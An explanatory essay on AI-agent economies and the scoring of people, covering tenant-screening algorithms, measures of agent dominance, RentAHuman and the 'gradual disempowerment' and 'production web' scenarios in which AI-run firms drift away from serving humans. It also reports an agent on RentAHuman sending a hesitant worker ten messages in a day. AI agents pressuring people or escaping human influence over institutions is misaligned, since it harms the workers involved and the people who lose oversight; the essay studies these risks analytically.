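# Economies run by AI agents and the scoring of human conduct

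## The scenario and the terms needed to discuss it

In some scenarios for the future of AI, AI agents make most economic decisions, and people get work, credit, housing and services according to scores for their trustworthiness and worth. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts in the world, for example by buying, selling or hiring. No country has such an economy in 2026, but parts of it exist, including a good number in the rental market.

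### A tenant applies for a flat

In an imaginary case, a woman is moving to a new city for work. She tells the AI agent on her phone what she can pay, which districts she would accept and when she has to move. The agent searches the listings and applies for a flat. The landlord's agent requests three scores: her bank's estimate of how likely she is to miss a payment, her employer's rating of her reliability, and a shared rating from her past landlords. The employer's rating is low because she took a lot of unplanned leave last year while her father was ill. The landlord's agent ranks her below another applicant and declines her application. Her own agent records the refusal and applies for the next flat on the list. All this takes a few seconds, and no human on either side reads the application.

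Something close to the refusal has already happened. *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case* (Bedayn, 2024) describes how Mary Louis applied for an apartment in Massachusetts in 2021 and got an email saying that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy. The service included an algorithm from SafeRent Solutions, a firm that scores rental applicants. Louis sent references from two landlords showing she had paid her rent early or on time for 16 years. The management company replied that it took no appeals and could not override the result. Louis, who is Black and had a housing voucher, then led a class action alleging that the score discriminated by race and income, partly because it ignored vouchers and relied on credit history. SafeRent settled in 2024 for more than $2.2 million without admitting fault. Its lawyers had argued that SafeRent was not liable because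 the landlord or manager made the final decision. The management company had told Louis the opposite, so neither company accepted that it had made the decision.

Scores like hers are common. Most American landlords use screening reports, according to *Tenant Background Checks Market* (2022), a study by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and many screening firms add a risk score or a recommendation such as "accept" or "reject". For *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed more than 1,000 renters and 400 landlords in California. Almost two-thirds of the landlords had received a report with an AI-generated score or recommendation. Only 3% of the renters could name a screening company when asked who had checked them, while 76% named their landlord or property manager. The answers are self-reported and TechEquity wants tighter rules, but the gap between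 landlords' and renters' answers is too wide for these possible biases to explain much of it.

The agents are newer, and the evidence for them is thinner. *How AI is changing the apartment search* (Swartz, 2026) describes chatbots that answer renters' questions and schedule tours. *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters* (Bisaha, 2026) reports on landlords who use them to deal with tenants, and on one renter who just wants help from a human. The strongest claims come from an unsigned local story, The San Francisco Focal's *San Francisco Renters Deploy AI Agents in a Desperate Apartment Hunt* (2026). It quotes Vince Korta, whose firm manages roughly 7,500 units and uses software that books tours on its own. Korta would "be shocked if two AI agents weren't talking to each other" to arrange them. Another manager, Ryan Shane, received an application two minutes after a listing went live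 and suspects that an agent sent it. Both men are guessing that renters use agents, and booking a tour is a much smaller task than letting a flat.

The imaginary case goes beyond all this in two ways. Humans are no longer involved on either the employer's or the landlord's side, and the landlord's agent reads a rating that an employer made for its own purposes. The CFPB notes that some screening firms already let landlords set automatic rules about an applicant's income and employment, but an employer's opinion of someone's reliability is a different kind of information.

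### Two claims that can hold separately

The scenario combines two claims. The first is that AI agents run most of the economy. The second is that scores govern conduct, meaning that people's access to important things depends on how somebody has rated them, and they behave accordingly. Either claim could come true without the other, and evidence for one is not by itself evidence for the other.

Suppose that agents run the economy and nobody scores people. The tenant's agent still finds the flat and the landlord's agent still answers, but the flat goes to whoever offers the most rent or applies first, and a deposit covers the landlord's risk. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a small market of this sort. Two people want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. Each has a personal assistant that holds information about its user's preferences,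 such as being close to the beach or to public transport. The assistants bid against each other without considering either user's character. The one that yields receives a payment in a virtual currency, which it can spend later on something its user wants more.

Such a world would have its own problems. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users, so a tenant with a cheap, less capable agent might repeatedly lose out on flats without anyone having judged her. They also expect that people will often be unable to oversee agents' decisions in real time, since an agent can make thousands of them in an instant. The agents might well score each other, too. The World Economic Forum's opinion piece *Trust is the new currency in the AI agent economy* predicts that trust between agents will rest on performance history, reputational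 data and predictable behaviour. Rating an agent is different from rating the person who uses it, but somebody could infer one rating from the other.

Scores could also govern conduct in an economy that people still run. A letting clerk opens the tenant's file, sees the employer's rating and turns her down in person. Something similar happened to Louis in 2021, when a management company's staff treated a score from SafeRent's software as final. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) points out that an economy can be highly digital without being fully agentic. A firm can use AI tools without giving them any economically meaningful agency. A scoring algorithm is a tool in this sense because it only returns a number.

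The two claims are still worth considering together because checking a score takes a person some time and an agent almost none. Software also handles a number more easily than a letter of reference, or did until language models became good at reading letters. It is less clear whether automation leads to more scoring. The CFPB thought that corporate landlords might rely more on screening reports, because their property-management software typically includes screening, and that small landlords seemed to prefer their own discretion. In a California survey two years later, TechEquity found AI screening most common among landlords with fewer units. The two findings are consistent if cheap products had reached small landlords in the meantime, but that is a guess.

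### The terms

An *AI agent* is an AI system that acts towards a goal over many steps. A program that searches the listings, picks out three flats and books the viewings is an agent, but a chatbot that tells a renter whether a building takes dogs is not. OpenAI released an early example, Operator, in January 2025. It uses a web browser much as a person would, by typing, clicking and scrolling (*An Economy of AI Agents*, 2025). The *agent economy* is the part of economic life in which AI agents deal with each other or with people.

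The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Someone who sells a house through an estate agent, for example, is a principal. In the case of the flat, the tenant is the principal of one agent and the landlord is the principal of the other. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes agents without principals, which would have identities independent of any human operator, own assets, enter binding agreements and build up reputations. The tenant's case does not depend on agents of this kind.

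A *trust score* is an estimate of how likely a person or agent is to behave as the scorer wants. Lenders, for example, use credit scores to estimate whether a borrower will repay. Scorers want different things, even when they score the same kind of person. According to the CFPB, TransUnion's tenant score treated evictions, three or more late payments and insufficient funds as bad outcomes. In its published validation, RealPage used payment defaults, the balance that tenants owed after leaving, or the percentage of move-outs. The same person could count as a good tenant under one definition but not the other. The CFPB found no independently validated public evidence that such scores reliably predict what tenants do.

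A *value score* is an estimate of how much a person or agent is worth to the scorer. A shop uses one when it sends its best discounts to the customers it expects to spend the most. Trust and value scores can easily differ. A tenant who pays on the first of every month and leaves after a year has earned a high trust score, but a landlord who wants to avoid an empty flat may prefer someone who pays late and stays for ten years. Commercial products can combine trust and value in a single number. According to the CFPB, SafeRent advertised a score that identifies applicants who are more likely to pay on time, take care of the property and stay longer.

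A *reputation system* collects reports of past conduct and makes them available to those deciding whom to deal with. The feedback beside a seller's name on eBay and the past landlords' rating in the tenant's case both come from such systems. Wilson and De Paoli (2019), in *On the ethical and political agency of online reputation systems*, see them as an effort to reduce or even remove the need for trust between people online by computing metrics from ratings, reviews and interaction histories. A reputation system can also work without a score, for example by showing a page of written reviews.

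A *blacklist* is a list whose members face set penalties, with no score involved. An airline might keep a blacklist of passengers it refuses to carry after a fight on board. A person is either on the list or off it, and years of uneventful flying do not offset the fight. Some landlords set similar "knock-out" rules, under which an open bankruptcy can disqualify an applicant whatever else is in the file. The distinction between lists and scores will matter for China's social credit system, which outsiders often picture as one number per citizen.

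*Social scoring* means rating people on their conduct or character and treating them better or worse for it, often in unrelated areas of life. For example, a landlord might reject an applicant because of a rating of her social media posts. TechEquity quotes marketing material from Tract, a data firm, that promotes a similar practice, using AI to analyze applicants' public social records for signs of undisclosed pets or smoking.

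The label's scope is debatable. Rohit Chopra, then director of the CFPB, applied it to tenant-screening algorithms. He objected that they select what one company calls "high-quality tenants", an opaque term that may exclude families who could pay the rent every month. A defender of screening could fairly answer that a history of unpaid rent is directly relevant to renting a flat. That answer does not justify using the employer's rating in the tenant's case, because the leave she took to look after a parent is little evidence of whether she will pay.

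### Where the scenario comes from

Landlords used to receive an applicant's credit report, criminal record and eviction history in raw form and draw their own conclusions. TechEquity traces the idea of compiling such data into a recommendation to consumer credit scoring, and adds that until recently the scores generally came with the raw data, but now they increasingly replace it. Credit scores themselves are also used beyond their original purpose. Many screening firms sell credit reports and scores as a complete basis for choosing a tenant, although only about 2% of adult renters have any rent payments in their credit files, according to estimates that the CFPB cites. People also tend to pay their rent before their other debts, so a poor record with credit cards may be a poor guide to how they will behave as tenants.

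The novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* (Doctorow, 2003) depicts a society that has cured death, ended scarcity and replaced money with Whuffie, a reputation score that anyone can look up on meeting a stranger. The narrator, Julius, argues that Whuffie measures what money only stood for. He says that in the old days a respected person would not starve even when broke, and a hated person could not buy safety. But the novel also shows how badly people with low scores are treated. When an old friend turns up with a score near zero, Julius's girlfriend shakes his hand and then discreetly wipes hers on her jeans. Later, Julius's own score falls so far that lifts stop responding to him and people take his belongings.

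Whuffie has no official value. Software polls the minds of people who know someone, and each observer sees a score that reflects how much the people they respect respect that person. Even so, Doctorow (2016) concluded in *Wealth Inequality Is Even Worse in Reputation Economies* that Whuffie "would make a terrible currency". It accumulates among people who know how to flatter or terrorise others, and a high score brings opportunities to earn a higher one.

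In "Nosedive", a 2016 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, everyone has a single public score. People use their phones to rate each encounter from one to five stars. Lacie, the main character, has a 4.2 and wants a 4.5, which would get her a discount on a luxury apartment. Her score slips to 4.183 on the way to the airport, and the airline will not rebook her on another flight because the seat requires a 4.2. A truck driver who gives her a lift lost her husband after a hospital passed him over for cancer treatment because of his score. The same score affects housing, travel and medical care, so the episode shows social scoring in its full form. However, people do the rating, as in Doctorow's novel, and neither story depends on an agent economy.

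*An Economy of AI Agents* examines what institutions agents' markets would need if, over the next decade, agents come to carry out long and complex tasks with little direct human oversight. Tomašev and colleagues discuss how far a "sandbox" could separate such markets from the human economy, and they expect a vast agent economy to emerge by accident unless people change course. These projections mainly concern how agents will trade and coordinate. Expecting such economies to score human conduct as well is a further step, and the case for it has to draw on industries that already score people, such as tenant screening.

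### What the tenant would need to know

The tenant learns only that she did not get the flat. To judge whether the system that rejected her is reasonable, she would first need to know what the scores optimise, which could be prompt payment, long stays, obedience to an employer, or something nobody chose. She would also need to know who controls the scores, since a bank, an employer, several landlords and the makers of two agents all contributed to the result. If she decided the system was bad, she would want to know what makes it last, and whether she and everyone else who disliked it could still get rid of it.

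## When AI agents would count as dominating an economy

Saying that AI agents "run" an economy can mean at least five things. Agents might carry out most transactions, make most decisions, earn most of the income, own most of the assets, or control who gets credit and work. An economy could meet any one of these criteria and be far from meeting the others, so anyone who claims that agents dominate it has to say which one they mean.

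### Five measures of dominance

The share of *transactions* that agents carry out is the easiest measure to count and to inflate. A household that pays one electricity bill a month could let an agent buy power every five minutes instead. The agent would make about 8,600 purchases a month, while the household used the same amount of power and perhaps spent the same money. A high share can also leave ownership unchanged. In high-frequency trading, which Tomašev and colleagues describe, algorithms far simpler than today's agents respond to stock prices in fractions of a second, but people and firms still own the stocks and keep the profits.

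The share of *decisions* is harder to measure, because a person may approve whatever the software recommends. *An Economy of AI Agents*, by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, discusses who should make the final decision. It cites a model by Zhong (2025) of a chain of decision-makers, each of whom may correct an existing error or add a new one. For yes-or-no decisions with a known right answer, the best order depends on each decision-maker's chance of correcting an error divided by their chance of introducing one. Whoever has the highest ratio should go last.

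Suppose a loan officer corrects 30% of the wrong decisions she sees and spoils 10% of the right ones, a ratio of 3. A program corrects 40% and spoils 5%, a ratio of 8. If 20% of decisions start out wrong and both review them, about 17% end up wrong when the program reviews last, and nearly 20% when the officer does. Hadfield and Koh think the last decision-maker is likely to be human for now, but not inevitably so. They also cite a fact-checking experiment in which letting the AI decide alone whenever it was confident enough was the best policy or close to it. A firm that worked this way would keep people for the hard cases, so the AI would make most of the decisions if most cases were easy.

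If the measure is *income*, "income earned by agents" has to mean income that their work brings in, because an agent's fee goes to its principal or its supplier. That income could stay small even if agents did most of the work. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that anyone can copy software at negligible cost, which makes the supply of agents almost unlimited and pushes their price down. Prices could hold up if agents perform better with more computing power, since clients with a lot at stake would pay for it.

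Agents' share of *assets* is zero as long as the law does not let them own anything. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer explains that an AI agent has no legal identity, so any contract it makes must belong to a developer, a company or a platform. Hadfield and Koh consider giving agents legal personhood, as the law once did for corporations. An agent would then need assets in its own name, which a court could seize to pay damages. The JURIST commentary cites another route, from a 1986 book by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen. He imagined a company that replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back its own stock until it has no owners. He argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this and that outsiders would hardly notice.

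*Control over credit and hiring* covers relatively few decisions, but many others depend on them. Someone with no job and no loan has fewer choices about where to live or what to buy. An agent has this control when its refusal is final and the applicant has no other employer or lender to apply to.

### Two imagined economies

In the first imaginary economy, the "budget economy", agents carry out 95% of trades within budgets that their human owners set, but people still grant loans and do the hiring. In the second, the "credit economy", agents carry out only 30% of trades but allocate all credit.

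| Measure | Budget economy | Credit economy |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions | Agents carry out 95% | Agents carry out 30% |
| Decisions | Agents make most by number, and owners set the budgets | People make most by number, if they can finance them |
| Income | Goes to people and their firms | Goes to people and their firms |
| Assets | People and their firms own them | People and their firms own them |
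| Credit and hiring | People control both | Agents control credit, and affect hiring through it |

A baker in the credit economy does her own buying and selling. She wants to borrow $60,000 to buy a second oven and hire an assistant to work it. Every lender uses an agent, and every agent turns her down. She doesn't buy the oven, hire the assistant or order more flour, and none of this shows up in the 30%, which counts only trades that happen. In the budget economy, an agent would order her flour and a person at the bank would decide about the loan. The credit economy is closer to the tenant's situation, although a newspaper that counted trades would report the opposite.

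The banks' owners, rather than their agents, dominate the credit economy if they can tell the agents to lend to bakeries again without losing money. In that case, the baker has the old problem of powerful lenders. But competition might take the choice away from the owners. If agents judge loans so much better than people that a bank with human loan officers goes under, no owner can afford to overrule the agents, even though each still has the authority to do so.

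The budget economy has a similar weakness, because a budget doesn't determine how much an agent gets to decide. A weekly limit of $50 for groceries leaves it little to decide. Hadfield and Koh quote a much broader instruction, to make $1 million on a retail platform within a few months from an investment of $100,000. An owner who gives that instruction caps the losses but decides almost nothing else. Whether either economy would disempower people, meaning that they lose effective influence over the institutions that shape their lives, depends on how much the owners can still change.

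### Why agents would change which firms exist

The main economic argument that agents will spread goes back to Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist when people could buy every service on the market. He answered that using a market has costs of its own, because someone has to learn the prices, negotiate, write a contract and check the work. Economists call these transaction costs, and a firm does a job in-house when those costs are too high.

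A courier would cost the baker $10 a day less than a driver on her payroll, but finding one, agreeing a price and checking that the cakes arrived would take $15 worth of her time, so she employs the driver. If an agent could do that work for a few cents, she would save money by buying deliveries instead, and the driver's job would disappear. Shahidi and colleagues expect significant shifts in such "make-or-buy" boundaries, because agents could very cheaply perform the activities that make up transaction costs. They expect agents to be adopted first where people already pay an intermediary or use a big matching platform, as in property and job search.

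Costs inside the firm may fall too, which would favour larger firms. People can pass on information only so fast, and most dislike work, so a large firm spends a lot on meetings and supervision. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh suggest that these limits on firm size are specific to humans. Agents exchange information almost instantly, a firm can copy what one agent learns to all the others, and developers could in principle design agents that do not shirk. The chapter cites a model in which falling organisational costs suddenly shift an economy from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across industries. The baker might then sell the business to a conglomerate instead of hiring couriers.

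Whether agents lead to giant firms depends on whether costs fall faster within firms or between them, and neither chapter settles that. The case for giant firms also assumes that agents do what the firm wants, but Hadfield and Koh themselves warn that agents may be harder than people to control or work with because they are opaque.

Agents would also make trades that nobody bothers with today. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027 and keeps many such talks going at once, since it doesn't have to give up free time to do so. This complicates any measure based on transactions. Suppose people make 100 trades a week, and agents then add 1,900 tiny new ones. Agents would then carry out 95% of trades, even though people still made 100 a week.

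Easy transactions can also congest a market. When an agent can write a tailored job application with almost no effort or expense, applicants have reason to send hundreds each, and employers struggle to pick the right candidate. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with fees or limits, and they argue that markets full of agents will need identity checks, verified credentials and reputation mechanisms. These measures don't require scoring people's character, but an employer with 5,000 applications would find a numerical score useful for sorting them.

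The internet's effect on prices is a reason to doubt the neater predictions. Shahidi and colleagues note that price differences between sellers largely persisted, although many economists had expected easier searching to eliminate them. They add that firms may respond to capable agents by finding better ways to hide their prices.

### Sandbox economies

The transaction-cost argument leaves open how closely agents' markets would connect to everyone else's. Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with each other. They classify these economies by origin and permeability. Somebody may design a sandbox economy, or it may emerge as firms and people adopt agents for their own reasons. Permeability is the extent to which events inside the sandbox affect the human economy and vice versa.

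A regulator that let agents trade with play money on a closed network would have built a designed, sealed economy. If it let some of them sell to real customers, the economy would be designed but open. An economy could also emerge without being designed and stay partly sealed, for instance because agents and people found it awkward to do business with each other. An emergent, fully open economy would simply be agents taking part in the existing economy. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this but keep the word "sandbox" to draw attention to the alternatives.

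The paper assumes that the world is heading for the emergent, open kind of agent economy, and gives some reasons for this. Firms are adopting agents quickly, and shared technical standards such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to outside tools and services, make them easy to link. The stronger reason is a collective action problem. No single actor controls how permeable the economy is. A bank that walled off its own agents would lose the business they bring in, and would still be affected if other banks' agents caused a crash. Each bank therefore has a reason to connect, even if all of them would prefer a barrier.

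They worry about something like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. A separate currency for agents could slow the spread of such a shock, if regulators supervised its exchange for ordinary money. But a market completely cut off from the human economy would be of no use to it. The same group also discusses auctions and "mission economies" as ways to steer agents.

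How much a given share of transactions matters depends on permeability. If the 95% in the budget economy took place in a sealed sandbox, most people could ignore it. Credit cannot be sealed off in this way, because a loan decision affects the baker whatever system it came from.

### Payments and paid work in late 2026

Agents can already pay for things without a person triggering the payment. Under x402, a payment standard for the web, a site responds to an agent's request with a price, and the agent pays in digital currency to get what it requested. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested how well agents spend money this way. Twelve configurations, each a model with particular settings, worked through 80 payment tasks and 76 research questions, for a total of 1,872 runs. In the payment tasks, the agents chose among sellers, kept to a client's budget and filed an expense report. They could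 check that a quote matched the listed price and had not expired, and 26 of the tasks centred on adversarial transactions.

The purchases settled on a public blockchain in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, but the sellers in the payment tasks were simulations that shared a single wallet. A total of x402 payments on that blockchain would therefore include purchases in which no independent seller took part, and such experiments would have to be removed before the total could be compared with ordinary consumer spending. The benchmark shows that the payment technology works, but it does not estimate what agents spend outside tests and is not evidence that they make a large share of transactions.

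The evidence is better on whether agents can do work that people pay for. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, measures how often agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

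That sixteenfold rise in thirteen months makes it plausible that agents will have a large role in freelance work, but it only measures ability. A client who gives Fable ten projects can expect about four good results but does not know in advance which four, so somebody has to check all ten. If agents become reliable, competition between them may lower what the projects pay.

### RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks, such as photographing a shop or collecting a parcel. On its website in December 2026, RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles but did not say how many tasks had been paid for.

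Independent counts suggest that the platform has very little work for its registered workers. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, retrieved 303 publicly visible listings on 20 February, when the platform reported 539,000 registered workers. Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those recorded no place as filled. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places, of which workers seem to have filled 295, or one for about every 1,800 registered workers. The paper presents 295 as a number of listings, which cannot be right because 168 of the 303 were still open.

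A later audit, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), collected 981 listings on 31 May, more than the earlier study found. All but one came from RentAHuman, and 531 were marked "cancelled". The 787,000 advertised profiles amount to about 800 per listing in this audit, and about 21,000 per listing marked completed in February. The figures were collected months apart, and older or hidden tasks may be missing. Neither study observed payments, so the number of paid tasks is unknown, but no plausible correction would bring it near the number of profiles.

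The sums also look small. In *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, founder Alexander Liteplo claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks, which is four cents per user per month. A WIRED reporter who offered himself for $5 an hour earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

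It is also unclear how often an agent does the hiring. Mehta and Deshkumar traced 99 of their 303 listings, about a third, to software connections rather than the ordinary website, but a person can also post through such a connection. In May, after YeckehZaare had screened out adverts and other non-tasks, 72 of the remaining 779 listings were labelled as posted by an agent or bot and 676 as posted by a human. Those labels are not reliable either, because in February the platform had labelled nearly every listing "human", including all 99 that came through software. According to iProfesional's *RentAHuman pone a personas a trabajar para agentes de IA* (2026), Liteplo says that people who run or use agents usually post the jobs. The same article describes a worker in Budapest who earned $70 when a Hungarian artist hired him to hold up a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job".

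RentAHuman is small, but it fits the emergent, open pattern well. A three-person start-up runs it, and agents connect to it through MCP. JURIST found that it pays workers through ordinary cards and bank transfers, with no barrier between the agents' money and anyone else's.

### Which measures agents have reached

In late 2026, agents meet none of the five measures for a whole economy. They are furthest from meeting the asset ownership measure because the law gives them no way to own property, although a new statute or an ownerless company could change that without any advance in AI. They are also far from meeting the income measure. The *Remote Labor Index* shows agents approaching the ability to do a good deal of paid freelance work, but their principals and suppliers would receive the payments.

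Simple algorithms already trade at high volume in stock markets, and agents have working payment systems, but the evidence from RentAHuman and x402 falls far short of showing that agents handle a substantial share of ordinary commerce. Agents come closer to dominating decisions inside a few experimental firms. An agent called Luna runs much of the daily business of Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. PCWPlus' *Elérkeztünk oda, hogy a mesterséges intelligencia valójában kirúgott egy valódi embert*, a Hungarian report based on one by Business Insider, describes how Luna spent months trying to help an employee who kept turning up late. Luna dismissed the employee only after a human prompted it.

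Of the measures of dominance, control over credit and hiring is the closest to being met today, though mostly by scoring tools rather than agents. When Mary Louis applied for an apartment in 2021, the management company treated her score as a decision it could not override. A lender that works the same way could replace its scoring software with an agent, and a borrower it refused would have no way to tell that it had.

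## Why an economy run by AI agents might stop serving people

People get much of what they have because somebody wants their money or their work. A landlord who dislikes a tenant, for example, may still let her a flat because he wants the rent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could gradually end this dependence on people, in one institution after another. People could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture even if no AI system rebelled, nobody planned it, and every agent did what its principal asked.

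The paper makes six claims, which come down to four premises:

1. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people's labour, spending, taxes and consent.
2. Competition favours firms and states that replace people with AI.
3. Once AI has replaced people, they lose the leverage they had from being needed.
4. A loss of influence in the economy spreads to the state and to culture.

If all four are true, people end up disempowered. In the worst case they cannot afford food or energy, even though the economy is growing.

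### Why institutions have needed people

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. A firm that wants to grow therefore usually has to make something people want and pay other people to make it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy gives people a fair amount of what they want, though they don't claim that the results are just, and they note that markets have also sustained human trafficking. People get some of this deliberately, through strikes, boycotts and votes, but the paper attributes more of it to the fact that little gets done without them. This is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy that can run without people.

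States have depended on people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance pushed states to become more responsive. A government that needed educated workers and a motivated army had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. The closest available test of this argument is the "rentier state", which gets much of its income from sources such as oil. Its rulers bargain less with ordinary citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

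Norway doesn't fit this premise well, because it earns a great deal from oil and remains a solid democracy. Many countries also look after people who are too ill ever to work, which suggests that moral conviction has some influence. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still taxes wages and needs Norwegians to staff its ministries. Norway is good evidence that resource income does not by itself undo a working democracy. But Norway and the oil monarchies are both weak evidence about how a state would act if it needed no workers or soldiers.

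### Competition and the price of human work

Suppose two delivery firms compete for the same customers. One has a manager approve every route change, and the other lets an AI agent change routes by itself. If the agent is good enough, the second firm delivers faster and charges less, so the first has to copy it or shrink. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure on larger decisions, such as where to invest. They add that a firm can copy an AI system for the cost of computing, whereas a person takes years to train. Employers also pay social contributions and follow safety rules for their staff, but face few equivalent costs for software. Expecting automation could itself speed it up, because fewer people will train for a job they think is about to disappear.

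The paper, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argues that AI may differ from earlier machines by competing with people for new jobs as well as old ones. Earlier machines replaced narrow tasks, such as weaving and arithmetic, and people found other work.

People could still find work even if AI were better than them at everything, but that work might not pay a living wage. By the principle of comparative advantage, as long as computing power is scarce, it makes economic sense to use AI where it is most valuable and leave the rest to people. But if an agent can do an hour's bookkeeping for 50 cents, an employer has little reason to pay a bookkeeper more than that for the same work. How far wages would fall depends on the price of computing and on how many customers will pay extra for a human.

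Wages may also be a poor warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by Korinek's work with Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Ten years of rising wages would therefore neither refute nor support the premise.

Firms that replace people with AI agents too early can currently lose business to competitors, since even Claude Fable 5.2 fails more than half of the projects in the *Remote Labor Index*. The argument that an economy run by agents might stop serving people therefore depends on a forecast that agents will become more reliable.

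### Firms that sell to each other

Two earlier scenarios describe how firms without workers might also do without human customers. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote about an "ascended economy", in which groups of automated companies form self-sufficient sectors. In 2023 the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a "production web", which grows out of competition. Companies automate their operations to work faster, and they prefer to trade with other fully automated companies because those deals close faster.

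The second pressure would cause such firms to drift away from people. A supplier's agent that can agree a sale in two seconds has a reason to avoid a buyer whose purchasing manager takes two days. Every firm speeds up by dropping its slowest partners, which are the ones that employ humans. In the passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, the companies in the finished web "had no production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being". In 2024 Critch's own guess was that there was a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to human extinction.

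A simple loop needs only three companies. One generates electricity, one makes chips and one runs data centres, and AI systems manage all three. The power company sells to the other two. The chip maker sells to the data-centre company, which rents out the computing that the AI managers run on. Each company's spending is another's revenue, so they can go on paying each other even if households buy nothing. The loop can grow as long as each year's output of electricity and chips more than replaces what the companies use up.

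At first these companies would also have human customers. Suppose they sell $90 billion a year to people and $10 billion to each other, and that sales to people grow by 2% a year while sales within the loop grow by 15%. These growth rates are invented, but in the production web, sales within the loop would likewise grow faster than sales to people. After 19 years, the companies would sell more to each other than to people. After 20, they would sell about $164 billion to each other, or 55% of the total, and about $134 billion to people.

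People in this example end up buying almost 50% more than they did at the start. Kulveit and colleagues call such an outcome *relative* disempowerment, because people stay prosperous while their share of economic influence shrinks. It becomes *absolute* if they can no longer meet their basic needs, which could happen if the loop outbid them for something scarce. If a data centre can earn 40 cents from a unit of electricity and a baker can earn only 25 cents, the power company will sell it to the data centre. But high prices would encourage the company to build more power stations, which might eventually make the baker's electricity cheaper. Land is a more serious problem because nobody can make much more of it.

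### Who the final buyers are

An ordinary power company buys turbines because it expects households, or firms that supply households, to buy the electricity. In a loop run by AI agents, turbines power chip production, the chips provide computing, and the agents use that computing to plan more turbines. Official statistics would not show the difference clearly, because they count new turbines and chips as investment, which is part of GDP. GDP could therefore rise for years while households bought nothing extra.

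The final buyer could still be a person, such as a shareholder who spends her dividends on a house, or a government that wants computing for its army. It could even be the AI managers. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the "A-corp", a new type of company that people would own and AI systems would run. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might let its AI managers use some of the company's assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary. There might also be no final buyer, if the companies reinvest every dollar they make.

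The loop stops serving human demand only if AI systems spend the proceeds or nobody does. Even a company that reinvests all its profits serves its shareholders in a limited sense, by making them richer on paper. They could also demand dividends, unless the company had bought back all its own shares, as in Dan-Cohen's thought experiment.

This makes human ownership of capital a serious objection to the third premise. People who own the machines don't need wages to have leverage. In reply, Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough to keep power when the economy is changing fast. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

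Competition between owners could also stop the economy from serving people. Suppose two investors each have $1 million and earn 10% a year. One spends half of her return and the other spends nothing. After 30 years the first has $4.3 million and the second has $17.4 million, so the one who used her wealth for human purposes controls only a fifth of their combined wealth. Capital accumulates with the owners who reinvest the most, so an AI-run fund that never paid out would do best.

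Neither argument shows that owners become poor. The first investor is more than four times as rich as she was, and many aristocrats kept their estates. Owning enough seems to protect people fairly well against absolute disempowerment. But most people have few shares or none, and for them the objection only works if somebody redistributes the wealth.

### Taxes and votes

Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp mainly to help courts work out which AI did what. Every A-corp would have identifiable human owners, hold property in its own name and sign its actions with a secure digital certificate. One worry is that successful A-corps would accumulate resources and hasten the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Arbel and colleagues reply that the returns from automation will go to someone, and that without A-corps there is a good chance they will go to the few companies that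 develop the technology.

They also point out that governments can tax an A-corp and share out the proceeds, perhaps among people who lost their jobs to automation, or among everyone as a basic income. A nurse may drop a shift if her tax rate goes up, because she would rather have the time off. An AI system may not value leisure, so a tax on its earnings might not reduce its work as much.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the case for redistribution a year earlier. They accept that it could replace lost wages but argue that it moves the problem to the state. A government that depends on the baker's taxes has a reason to want her bakery to do well, which gives her some economic leverage over it. Once she depends on a monthly payment from the government, it loses nothing when she does badly, and it has leverage over her because it can threaten to stop the payment.

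Voting therefore matters a great deal. Arbel and colleagues note that humans will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Voters could ban AI from critical sectors, or introduce licences that let an A-corp grow only as it builds a record of trustworthiness. They could also require developers to vary their training methods, so that AI systems do not all have the same goals.

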